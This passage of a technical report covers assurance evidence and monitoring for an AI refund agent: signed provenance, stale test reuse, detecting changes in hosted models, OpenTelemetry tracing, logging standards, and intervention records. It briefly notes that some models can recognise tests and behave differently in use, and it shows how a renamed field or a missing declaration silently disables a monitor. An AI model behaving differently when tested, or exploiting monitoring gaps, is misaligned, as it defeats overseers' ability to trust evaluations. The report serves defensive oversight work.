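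The in-toto framework also has a ready-made predicate for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of tests that passed, failed or raised a warning. It has no field for a score, a number of cases or a threshold, so the retailer would have to define its own predicate and get other companies to make their tools read it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that builds a software package. Under SLSA's *Build*, level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the package was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign that record, and level 3 also requires the platform to resist tampering during the build.

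Sigstore makes signing easier because signers don't have to guard a key for years. A person or program logs in through an existing identity provider, such as GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. A temporary key signs the file, and a public log that nobody can rewrite stores the signature and the time. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by its services might go undetected if no outsider monitors the logs.

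Two attacks in 2026 showed the limits of provenance. In May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a software project, and every file had valid provenance that correctly named the project's repository and release process. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers put code into a cache that the release process later used, and that code stole the signing credentials from memory. A level 3 platform would have kept the cache and the credentials out of their reach. It probably wouldn't have stopped the September attack described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen access to change the source code itself, and the build platform then built and signed the changed code.

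A signature does not make a test result complete or true either, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) also point out in *Agentic process evidence*. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that in-toto and Sigstore can tie a file to the process that built it, but not a reported number to the computation that produced it. An engineer with an authorised key could type "4 in 1,000" into a record and sign it without running a single case. The retailer can make this harder by letting only the test program use the key and having the program sign each result as soon as the run ends.

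Few evaluation tools cryptographically sign their results. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the evaluation services from AWS, OpenAI and Google did. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent tests, acknowledges that anyone who handles its current reports could edit them, and lists signing as future work.

### Replaying 714 pipelines

Signatures can't reveal a dependency that nobody declared, so how safe it is to reuse evidence depends on how often declarations are incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this happens in public machine-learning projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool. DVC splits a project into stages, such as data preparation, training and evaluation. A project file lists each stage's command, dependencies, parameters and outputs, and DVC reruns a stage only when a listed item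 changes. In the study, each stage represents an assurance check, and its output represents the evidence.

They replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 projects. For each commit, they compared the stages DVC would have rerun with a reference list of what each stage used. A program built that list by starting from the stage's script and following its imports (the other code files it loads), then the imports of those files, and so on. It also added configuration files named in the code, and it ignored changes to comments and formatting. They counted a stale reuse whenever DVC would have kept a result although something on the reference list had changed.

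| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared dependencies (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DVC's rule, but rerun everything if a changed file appears in no declaration | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

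DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it led to stale reuse in about one commit in thirty, affecting 218 projects (31%). More than half of all stages with a Python script failed to list at least one local code file they used, and 6% didn't list their own script. Most of these omissions cause no trouble for a long time, since the missing file seldom changes on its own. Evaluation stages had the highest rate of stale results, which is a problem because their output is the evidence. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.0% for data preparation.

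The study's design guarantees much of the near-perfect result from adding imports. The study checks each rule against a list of imports and configuration files, so a rule that adds all the imports can miss only the configuration files. The list omits files that the analysis couldn't see, such as those whose names a program assembles while running, so missing them doesn't count against either rule. The true rate of stale reuse is therefore probably higher than 0.4%.

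The last column also matters because a new version of a software library can change a result without any edit to the project's own code. This happened when an updated data library gave the HELM rerun a different set of test cases. Nobody can tell from the files alone which updates will change a result. Rerunning every Python stage after such an update still avoids about three quarters of the work, and for release evidence that seems a better choice than relying on the import rule alone.

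### How many stale results were wrong

A stale result can still be correct. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen cases of stale reuse by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of the 40 cases (35%), the change plausibly altered the result. One of these was a rewritten system prompt for an agent under test, which is nearly the same as the retailer's problem. In the other 22 cases with a real dependency, the change was harmless, such as an extra log message. Applying the 35% to all the commits suggests that about 1.2% of them reused a result that had plausibly changed, but the sample is so small that the 35% could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. The audit also covered only cases the analysis had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many the analysis missed.

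They then tried to settle the matter by running the code before and after the change, but only 3 of the 40 sampled cases gave a usable comparison. The output changed in one, where someone had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file, and stayed the same in the other two. In another case, the stage ran before the change and crashed after it. Four stages gave different outputs when run twice on the same version, and the remaining 32 couldn't be run properly, often because a file or package was missing. Three comparisons are too few to estimate anything, but the failures fit the main finding, since a stage that needs an unlisted file has an incomplete declaration.

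The projects are also a poor guide to industry, where companies may declare dependencies either more or less carefully than these projects do. Many public DVC repositories are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. Commits also aren't equivalent to releases.

One of the projects is the published pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce its initial valuations of homes. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file didn't list the scripts that its stages ran as dependencies. In January 2024, a developer corrected one line in the evaluation script. The old line capped every estimated value at 1, and the new one raised anything below 1 to 1. The office uses statistics calculated from these values to judge whether assessments are uniform and whether they treat cheap and expensive homes alike. DVC would have kept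 the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that checked only declared dependencies would have accepted them.

The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the list, and in none of the 141 afterwards. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treat the later result as independent support for their method, but this support is weaker than it looks because their analysis follows imports only in Python. The scripts are in R, so once they were on the list, the analysis had little left to flag. The replay also shows only what DVC's rule would have done. Staff may have forced a full run, and there is no evidence that any homeowner received a wrong valuation.

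### The prompt that nobody declared

Suppose the refund check declares the refund tool, the refund policy, the model settings and the test cases. The engineer leaves out the system prompt because the support team keeps it in a separate repository. The stored record shows 4 unauthorised refunds in 1,000 cases, a passing result.

The support manager now adds the sentence about settling complaints in the first conversation. This changes the prompt's digest, so the planner reruns the checks that declare the prompt. The tone-of-voice check declares it and passes again. The refund check doesn't declare it, so the planner keeps its old record. The gate finds an authorised signature, the right contract and context, matching digests, a recent date and a pass, so it releases the agent, even though the agent makes unauthorised refunds in 3% of test cases.

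As a safeguard for unexplained changes, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's planner reruns every mandatory check if a changed part appears in no check's declaration. Here the prompt appears in the tone check's declaration, so the safeguard doesn't trigger. Without the tone check, the planner would have rerun every mandatory check, which would have been safer for the retailer. The import rule wouldn't have helped either, since it adds code files and a prompt is usually plain text.

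Taking the declaration from the test itself would be more reliable. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend logging what a job actually reads and filling in its dependencies from the log. This is fairly easy for an agent, because the system prompt is part of the requests the model receives. The harness can compute the prompt's digest from those requests and withhold the signature if the digest matches nothing on the declared list. For a check that protects money, the retailer could also declare every fingerprinted part and accept the extra reruns.

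### Rerunning a sample

Another defence is to rerun some of the checks that the planner would have reused and compare the new results with the old. Suppose the retailer reruns a random fraction ρ of reused checks at each release, and n releases rely on a stale result. The chance that the sample misses the stale check every time is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With 10% sampling and 20 such releases, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Sampling would eventually reveal most gaps, but it would take ten releases on average, and customers would receive wrongful refunds in the meantime.

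Only releases made after the undeclared change count towards n. If the manager first edits the prompt at the sixteenth release, only five of the first 20 releases are affected, and the chance of missing the gap is 59%. The formula also holds only if a rerun always exposes the problem. If a rerun does so only 35% of the time, the share of audited changes that plausibly mattered, the chance of missing the gap over 20 releases rises from 12% to about 49%.

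Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this on the histories of the 714 projects. When a 10% sample exposed a missing dependency and the project declared only that one, stale reuse fell by only 22%, even if every rerun showed a difference, because new files kept introducing other undeclared dependencies. Switching the whole project to automatic import lists after the first discovery cut stale reuse by 55%, and using those lists from the start cut it by 87%. So a mismatch is better treated as a sign that a project's declarations are generally unreliable than as a single missing dependency to fix.

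### When the same input gives different outputs

The proof that partial and full retesting agree does not hold for tests with random results. Its third condition allows such tests if both approaches use the same statistical rule, but that rule can pass one run and fail the next. For example, an agent whose true rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.5% has about a 44% chance of passing under the retailer's one-sided rule, which allows at most 4 failures in a 1,000-case test. Two runs of the same version would therefore give opposite decisions almost half the time.

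Reusing an earlier result still provides a weaker guarantee. If nothing relevant has changed, the stored result is as good a sample of the agent's behaviour as a new run would be, and reusing it carries the same risk of error as testing once. But the errors no longer average out, because a lucky pass supports every later release until it expires, whereas repeated testing would probably have produced a failure at some point. The retailer can limit this by adding the results of sampled reruns to the old counts. After three runs it would have 3,000 cases to judge instead of 1,000, provided that it fixes the number of runs in advance and keeps the bad results.

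Randomness also limits what an outsider can verify. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes using a security chip to tie an agent's outcome to the state of the machine that produced it. A third party still couldn't expect to reproduce a randomly sampled answer. The demonstration used a stand-in for the model file, so it doesn't show that the method works with a real one.

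### When the hosted model changes unseen

The retailer knows the provider's model only by name, and that name can stay the same when the model changes, so the second condition of the proof also fails.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long such evidence lasts. The study had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying the founder's gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available a year later under the same name and through the same channel. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths of its original size. Successor models showed the same bias in different sizes and forms. A finding that a bias exists may therefore still hold after a model is replaced, but the measured size may not, and the retailer's 1% limit depends on size. Only one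 model could be compared under an unchanged name, so the study shows that the size of a bias can change under the same name, but not how common this is.

Providers offered zero to six months' notice of changes, but Facchini found that they missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. Facchini wants every response to carry a version record and every model change to trigger a new audit. Until providers do this, customers have to check for changes themselves.

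Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes different customers' requests together. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

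S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each period, and n is the number of tokens. To check whether S is larger than chance would explain, the test repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, while repeating a small algebra exam every hour would cost $332 and be less sensitive. However, only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

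*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested a monitor for services that return only text. The monitor takes an hourly fingerprint of a model's behaviour. It detected every deliberate change at the next fingerprint except a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They detected 0.8 likely changes per endpoint per year at one hosting company, Chutes, and 2.2 at another, Fireworks. The retailer can use these rates as a rough basis for setting a maximum age for evidence. If changes arrive at random, a model has about an 82% chance of staying the same for three months at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one. The retailer's own provider may have a higher or lower rate than either company.

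A detector can do better than a fixed expiry date, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's planner can require particular checks to be rerun after an event during operation, and an alarm from the detector could be one such event. The alarm wouldn't show whether the model had become more generous with refunds, so the retailer would have to rerun the refund test.

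## Logging what the system does in use

The retailer's tests use conversations written in advance, so only the logs can show what the agent does with real customers. The retailer's log contains just the amount and time of each refund, which is enough to add up a day's refunds but not to identify the ones that broke the policy.

| To find out | The log needs |
|---|---|
| Whether a refund was unauthorised | Order number, amount, dates of purchase and refund, and the policy in force |
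| Which version of the agent paid it | The identifier computed from the list of parts |
| What led to it | The customer's messages, and the order data and policy text the model received |
| How common such refunds are | Every conversation, including those without a refund |

These facts come from different places: the agent's software has the messages, the order database has the purchase date, and the payment service has the amount that left the account. Participants in the NIST workshops described this kind of fragmented logging. Rao and colleagues also cite research on systems with many agents, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. They collected remarks and excerpts without counting how many organisations have each problem, so their work shows that these obstacles exist but not how common they are.

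The separate logs need a shared identifier. Matching them by time is unreliable because server clocks differ and two customers can receive the same amount in the same second.

### A trace of one refund

A trace is a record of the steps a system took to handle one request. Each step is a span, which has a name, a start and end time, and a set of fields. Every span also carries the trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. A program can therefore rebuild the sequence of calls as a tree, even if the clocks are out of sync.

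OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that give these spans and fields common names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document lookups and tool calls. Suppose a customer asks for a refund six weeks after the return period ended, and the agent pays it. The trace might look like this:

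```
invoke_agent refund-agent                     6.2 s
├── chat model-x                              1.1 s
├── execute_tool look_up_order                0.2 s
├── retrieval refund-policy                   0.1 s
├── chat model-x                              1.9 s
├── execute_tool issue_refund                 1.3 s
│   └── tools/call issue_refund (server)      1.1 s
└── chat model-x                              1.4 s
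```

The top span covers everything the agent did in response to the message. The first model call outputs a request to look up the order. The agent's software runs the lookup and fetches the refund policy, and the second model call outputs a request to issue a refund. The refund tool runs on another server, which adds its own span. The last model call writes the reply to the customer.

| Span | Fields recorded by default, where available | Fields recorded only if somebody opts in |
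|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.id`, `gen_ai.request.temperature` | The same three |
| `retrieval` | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
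| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `error.type` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

OpenTelemetry allows any string as the agent's version, and its examples are "1.0.0" and a date. The retailer can use the identifier computed from its list of parts, which changes with every prompt edit. If the logs had included this identifier when the accountant found refunds on expired orders, one query would have shown which prompt was in use.

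However, the fields listed for a tool span include neither the agent's version nor the conversation ID. An alert based only on `issue_refund` spans can't show which version issued the refund without looking up the parent span. The retailer could instead use a small program to copy both fields onto every tool span before the spans leave the agent.

### Calls to another server

If the refund server doesn't receive the trace ID, it starts a new trace, and the agent's record of requesting a refund has no link to the server's record of paying it.

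If the agent reaches its tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the request can carry the trace ID and the ID of the calling span in a field called `_meta`, in a format from the web standards body W3C. A finalized MCP specification note documents this use so that different implementations put the same keys in the same place. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* attribute list adds names for the method called and the protocol version.

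Both the agent and the tool server have to support passing trace information. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds this information to outgoing tool calls. It also reads the information on servers that run in the same process, but with version 1 of the official MCP package it has to modify the package's private code to do so. Version 2 passes the information on without that change. A refund tool that another company hosts might still ignore the trace information, so the retailer should also store the payment service's own transaction number.

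OpenTelemetry's general tool tracing and its MCP tracing can both record the same call. A monitor that counts refunds by counting spans might then count one refund twice, so it should count distinct transaction numbers instead.

### Attaching a score to a refund

A script or a member of staff still has to determine whether the refund was allowed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, that records the result and attaches it to the step it concerns.

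| Field | Value for this refund |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | unauthorised-refund |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | 1 |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | fail |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | Paid 42 days after the return period ended |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | The model response that requested the refund |

The event should be a child of the span it judges. If the evaluator doesn't have that span's ID, it can give the ID of the model's response instead. This is less precise for tool calls because one response can request two refunds.

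OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so it provides the label. The label makes a single result readable, but the event has no fields for the metric's definition, the threshold or the evaluator. The engineer's first script checked only amounts, yet it could have written "unauthorised-refund: pass" for this payment in a valid event. The retailer therefore needs a custom field that links the event to the exact version of its check.

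### Unstable field names

OpenTelemetry has changed these conventions with almost every release. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the way chat history is recorded, version 1.38 added the evaluation event, and version 1.39 added MCP. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative-AI conventions, which had 123 open issues later that month. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the definitions moved there in June so they could develop on their own schedule. On 21 August, the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. As of early December, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old documentation, gave no release number or date for a stable version.

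Renaming a single field can disable a monitor. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, which names the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Suppose the retailer has an alert that selects model calls by `gen_ai.system` and fires if more than 5% of them fail. After the logging library switches to the new name, the query finds no calls, so the alert does not fire during an outage and the dashboard shows zero errors.

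Changing the field name in the query may not be enough either. The provider xAI is listed as `xai` among the old field's values and as `x_ai` among the new field's.

Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing libraries should keep sending the old names until a user sets an option, and then send only the new ones. This prevents an ordinary software update from breaking an alert. But two services in one company can use different names for years, and an alert written for one will miss the other.

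A field's format can also change while its name stays the same. In spring 2026, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` held the descriptions of an agent's tools in whatever format the source system used. By late November, OpenTelemetry required a common schema for it. A digest computed from this field would have changed even if the tools had not.

The retailer can protect itself by storing the version of the conventions with each trace, and by raising an alert whenever a query that normally returns thousands of calls returns none. Any conversion to another set of field names should keep the original fields. The monitoring company Arize does this when it converts OpenTelemetry's fields to OpenInference, a competing set of names, so users can go back to the original fields if the conversion was wrong.

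### Recording what people wrote

By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts, messages, tool inputs or tool results. A monitor would see that the agent called `issue_refund` at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not the amount, the order or what the customer said. The retailer's existing log contains more than this.

OpenTelemetry explains the default by noting that the content is often sensitive and large, and that companies may need different access rules for operational and customer data. It describes three ways to handle content.

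| Mode | What a monitor can see | Privacy cost | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record no content | Which tools the agent called, when, and whether the calls failed | Lowest, but times and conversation IDs can still point to a person | The default |
| Record content on the spans | Everything the model received and wrote | Anyone who can open the monitoring system can read customers' messages, possibly including staff of an outside vendor | Small volumes where privacy rules allow it, such as tests before release |
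| Store content separately and put a reference on the span | The same, for people with permission | A second collection of personal data, though with its own access rules and deletion dates | Production systems with large volumes or sensitive data |

Separate storage is the best of these for a live refund agent but the least interoperable. OpenTelemetry's text has only a "TODO" where a common format for the references should be, so one vendor's monitor could read the span but not find the conversation in another vendor's store.

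OpenTelemetry also recommends calling the upload program for every conversation, even one whose trace the system discards to save space. The store may therefore contain messages that no trace refers to, and the retailer's deletion rules have to cover those messages. The program can also remove card numbers and addresses before anything is saved, which is a good reason to use one.

The retailer can avoid much of the problem by recording facts instead of text. When the refund tool runs, it can compute the number of days since the return period ended, compare the amount with the maximum, and write both results to its span with a digest of the policy. These custom fields are enough to identify the late and oversized refunds in the invented example, and they contain nothing the customer wrote. Staff would need the text only for the cases the fields flag and for a small random sample, which they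 would check for problems that no field covers, such as customers lying about a delivery.

Even a full-text trace doesn't fully explain a refund. It contains what the model received and wrote but, as Wang points out, not the model's private reasoning. If 30 late refunds all follow a threat to leave a bad review, the retailer has a plausible cause, which it can test by rerunning the conversations without the threat.

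Removing the text from a log doesn't make it anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research that found timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its users, even if the user IDs reveal nothing. They also cite a warning that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, or may have promised business customers not to share them. A shared assurance layer should therefore pass counts and judgements between companies by default, and leave the conversations with the company that holds them.

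### What the logging standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association, these logs have three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- supporting the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, which Article 72 requires
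- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation, under Article 26(5)

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, providers have to decide which events to log.

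Two standards are supposed to help them: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, writes that the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one maps that content to the Act so that providers who follow the European standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity.

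Neither standard was finished in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and EN 18229-1 was in public enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. In September, the EU site StandICT still listed ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, as a final draft. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties leaves some time to complete both standards.

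The earlier public draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the basis for deciding what to log. It requires logging functions to record events that help identify risky situations, and to make related entries traceable where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Events that trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, possible attacks, signs of drift, and interventions by people. The provider must document, as applicable, why it chose these events, how accurate the timestamps are, and what the system does when the log is full. For the refund agent, the provider would have to decide whether the agent may keep paying refunds that nobody can review because they weren't logged.

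EN 18229-1 covers similar topics in relation to the Act's requirements. VDE lists its topics as implementing logs, using risk management to choose which events to log, supporting monitoring by providers and users, writing instructions for use, and the special rules for biometric identification.

Neither document appears to specify a wire format, the exact layout in which one program sends data to another. The ISO/IEC draft mentions JSON, XML and protocol buffers only as examples. Its information model, which describes the items in a log and how they relate, is in an informative annex, so following it is optional. VDE also concludes that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Two providers could therefore both comply and still need a converter to read each other's logs.

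The ISO/IEC draft makes converters easier to write because it requires providers to document their log structures and their interfaces with other systems. OpenTelemetry could supply much of the missing format. An OpenTelemetry span has a place for four of the draft's five typical parts of a log entry (time, source, event type and content). It has no place for the fifth, severity, although it can have an error status.

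Article 72 requires the provider to assess how its system performs in use, but the customer that runs the system often holds the logs. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that model developers don't know how other companies use their models unless those companies monitor use and pass on the information. The ISO/IEC draft has separate clauses on access to logs for providers, users and third parties. According to VDE, third parties must have permission and be able to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

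The retailer's agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, but the risk-based approach is still useful. For each risk in its register, the retailer can record the event that would reveal the risk and the fields needed to recognise that event. For unauthorised refunds, the event would be an `issue_refund` span, and the fields would be the amount, the days since the return period ended, and the policy digest. A program can then check that these fields are arriving before anyone relies on the monitor.

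### Comparing a live score with a test score

Suppose the current version of the agent made unauthorised refunds in 4 of 1,000 test cases. Staff then review every refund from its first month in use and find 24 unauthorised ones, each in a different conversation.

| | Test | Live month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations with a refund | 500 | 2,000 |
| Conversations with an unauthorised refund | 4 | 24 |
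| Share of all conversations | 0.40% | 0.12% |
| Share of conversations with a refund | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Late requests, made after the return period | 400 | 500 |
| Unauthorised refunds among late requests | 4 (1%) | 20 (4%) |

The live agent looks more than three times better than it did in the test if the retailer divides by all conversations, and about 50% worse if it divides by conversations with a refund. The test check divides by all cases, so the live metric must divide by all conversations to match it. One participant told NIST that inconsistent ways of computing metrics had prevented their organisation from building common monitoring tools.

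The populations also have to match. Late requests made up 40% of the test but only 2.5% of live conversations, so a lower overall rate in use is what the retailer should expect. It can adjust for this by applying the test's failure rates to the live mix:

expected live rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here wₖ is the share of live conversations of type k, and rₖ is the failure rate for that type in the test. The expected failure rate is 2.5% × 1% + 97.5% × 0% = 0.025%, or 5 unauthorised refunds in 20,000 conversations, but there were actually 24.

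The prediction is less certain than it looks because the test included only 600 ordinary cases. It found no failures in them, but a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Over 19,500 ordinary live conversations, that rate would mean up to about 97 additional unauthorised refunds. Although a test made mostly of difficult cases is good at finding failures, it predicts the overall live failure rate poorly.

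Comparing the same type of request in the test and in use is more informative. The agent wrongly paid 1% of late requests in the test and 4% in use, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. This is a serious warning, especially as the engineer wrote the test cases to be harder than usual, and the overall rate of 0.12% does not show it. To make this comparison, the monitor has to identify late requests that the agent refused as well as those it paid, so the order lookup should also record the number of days since the return period ended.

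Many companies keep only some traces to save storage, which can distort the live figure. If the retailer kept every trace with a refund but only 10% of the others, its log would contain 3,800 conversations instead of 20,000. Dividing 24 by 3,800 gives 0.63%, five times the true rate. To correct this, the monitor has to divide the count for each group by the share of that group's traces kept, so the log has to store those shares.

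How well human review works also depends on which conversations are sampled. Unauthorised refunds can occur only in the 2,000 conversations in which the agent paid a refund, and the default traces already identify these. Reviewing 1,000 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000 would take half as many reviews as checking those 2,000, but reviewers would find only about one of the 24 unauthorised refunds on average, and none 29% of the time. Complaints are an even worse source, since few customers complain about receiving money by mistake. Participants in the NIST workshops saw a similar bias in pop-up surveys, which people tend to ignore unless they are unhappy.

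Finally, the time window must match. A month of logs may cover several versions, while a test covers only one. If the support manager edited the prompt after 14,000 conversations, and 18 of the 24 unauthorised refunds came afterwards, the rate rose from 0.04% to 0.30%, and the monthly figure of 0.12% describes neither version. The monitor should therefore group conversations by `gen_ai.agent.version` before comparing each group with that version's test. It should also compare similar seasons where it can, because late requests may be more common after Christmas.

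Recent results may also be incomplete. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct labels for live data are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. If staff take two weeks to review a refund, the last two weeks on a chart will look safer than they were unless the monitor counts unreviewed refunds separately.

Even when all four match, the scores may differ, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in use. If the test's simulated customers are easy to recognise, that alone could make its 1% for late requests too low. The retailer can check by replaying real late requests, with personal details removed, in the test environment and comparing the agent's decisions with those it made live.

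## Intervening and feeding the result back into the risk analysis

A log can show that the agent paid a late refund, but preventing the next one requires a program that acts before the refund is paid. The retailer puts a small policy program in front of the refund tool. It checks each request against the refund policy and instructs the tool not to pay if the return period has ended. Five steps, each with its own owner, now lead from the first signal to the risk register.

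| Step | Owner | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A detector, such as a date rule or a content filter | The order, the rule and the value that triggered it |
| Decision | The policy program | Pay, block or pass to staff, with the reason |
| Action | The refund tool | Whether it carried out the request |
| Effect | A program that reads the payment company's ledger | Whether money left the account |
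| Revised risk record | The person who owns the refund risk | New causes, treatments and limits |

### Monitor, warn and block

The OSCAL extension from Cilla Ugarte and colleagues has three settings for a failed check. "Monitor" logs the failure for a later audit, "warn" sends an alert without stopping the program, and "block" stops the program with an error. Their software applies these settings while a model is being trained or tested. For live use, they describe a monitoring agent that would read the same policy file, select the checks tagged for monitoring, and write its results in the same format. They did not build this agent, so enforcing a shared policy in live use is untested.

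The settings may not transfer easily from training scripts, where an engineer reads the error message after a stop, to live checks, where a customer is waiting for an answer. The extension's "block" setting is also ambiguous for a limit on a rate. If the share of unauthorised refunds exceeds its limit, "block" could mean stopping the current refund, all late refunds, the refund tool or the whole agent. The retailer needs two checks linked to the same risk: a rule that can block a single refund, and a monthly limit that switches the tool off and sends requests to staff. Each check should also specify what it stops and who may restart it.

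Commercial filters have different settings again. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists "Block" and "Detect (no action)", so another tool would have to send the alert for "warn". AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* has separate fields for what the filter detected and what it did. If a converter kept only the action, a harmful message that passed in "Detect" mode would look the same as a harmless one.

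### What a recorded block shows

A log entry that reads "refund blocked" could mean that the policy program decided to block the refund, that the refund tool received the order, that the tool carried it out, or that no money moved. *AIREP*, first published in August 2026 and revised in September, has a separate signed record for each.

| Record | What it can report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
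| Decision | Release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a person, or kill | Whether the order reached the tool |
| Control | The order was sent, received or not delivered | Whether the tool obeyed |
| Execution | The tool carried out the action, failed, or suppressed it | Whether money moved some other way |
| Effect | What an observer found afterwards | Whether the decision was right |

As with test results, a report can have a valid signature and still be false. If the execution record is missing, the tool may or may not have made the payment.

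The control record contains a digest of the action the policy program authorised, and the execution record contains a digest of the action the tool carried out. If staff approve a refund of $40 and the tool pays $80, the digests differ.

A separate program, the reconciler, compares the records. Each check ends as satisfied, failed, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. If the tool reports both "suppressed" and "executed" for one order, and nothing shows which attempt came first, the check is indeterminate. The overall result is "satisfied" only if every check is satisfied. A monitor that looks only for failures would miss cases where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

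The decision record names the policy behind a decision but doesn't have to identify the policy's version. The retailer should add the digest of its refund policy to the record, or an auditor may later judge the decision by the wrong return period.

The protocol's developer, Ali Toygar Abak, tested mainly whether the software follows its own specification. All 54 commands in the release test succeeded on Abak's machine. Abak also wrote 11 synthetic scenarios based on Hermes, an open-source agent, including an approval that timed out and an action that differed from the authorised one. An outside developer, who had the expected answers in advance, built a verifier that matched them in 17 of 18 cases. The project's records attribute the disagreement to a faulty expected answer. Another outsider wrote software that produces records, but for an older version of the protocol, so nobody has yet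 shown two independent programs exchanging records. The tests didn't measure speed or cover a system in production.

### Filters with different categories and scales

Decisions to intervene often rely on a general content filter, and the major providers' filters use different scales. The table draws on AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation from Microsoft, and OpenAI's *Moderation*.

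| | AWS | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| What the scale measures | Confidence that the content is harmful | Severity of the harm | Confidence that the content fits the category |
| Values | None, low, medium, high | Safe, low, medium, high | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of the setting "High" | Blocks even low-confidence detections | Flags only the most severe content | No such setting |

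An engineer who copied "High" from AWS to Microsoft would replace the strictest setting with the most lenient active one. Microsoft's documentation confusingly labels its "High" setting "most restrictive". By default, Microsoft filters content of medium and high severity and lets low severity through, which confirms that a higher threshold filters less. Reversing the scale wouldn't make the two filters equivalent, because a mild insult can be low in severity even when a filter detects it with high confidence.

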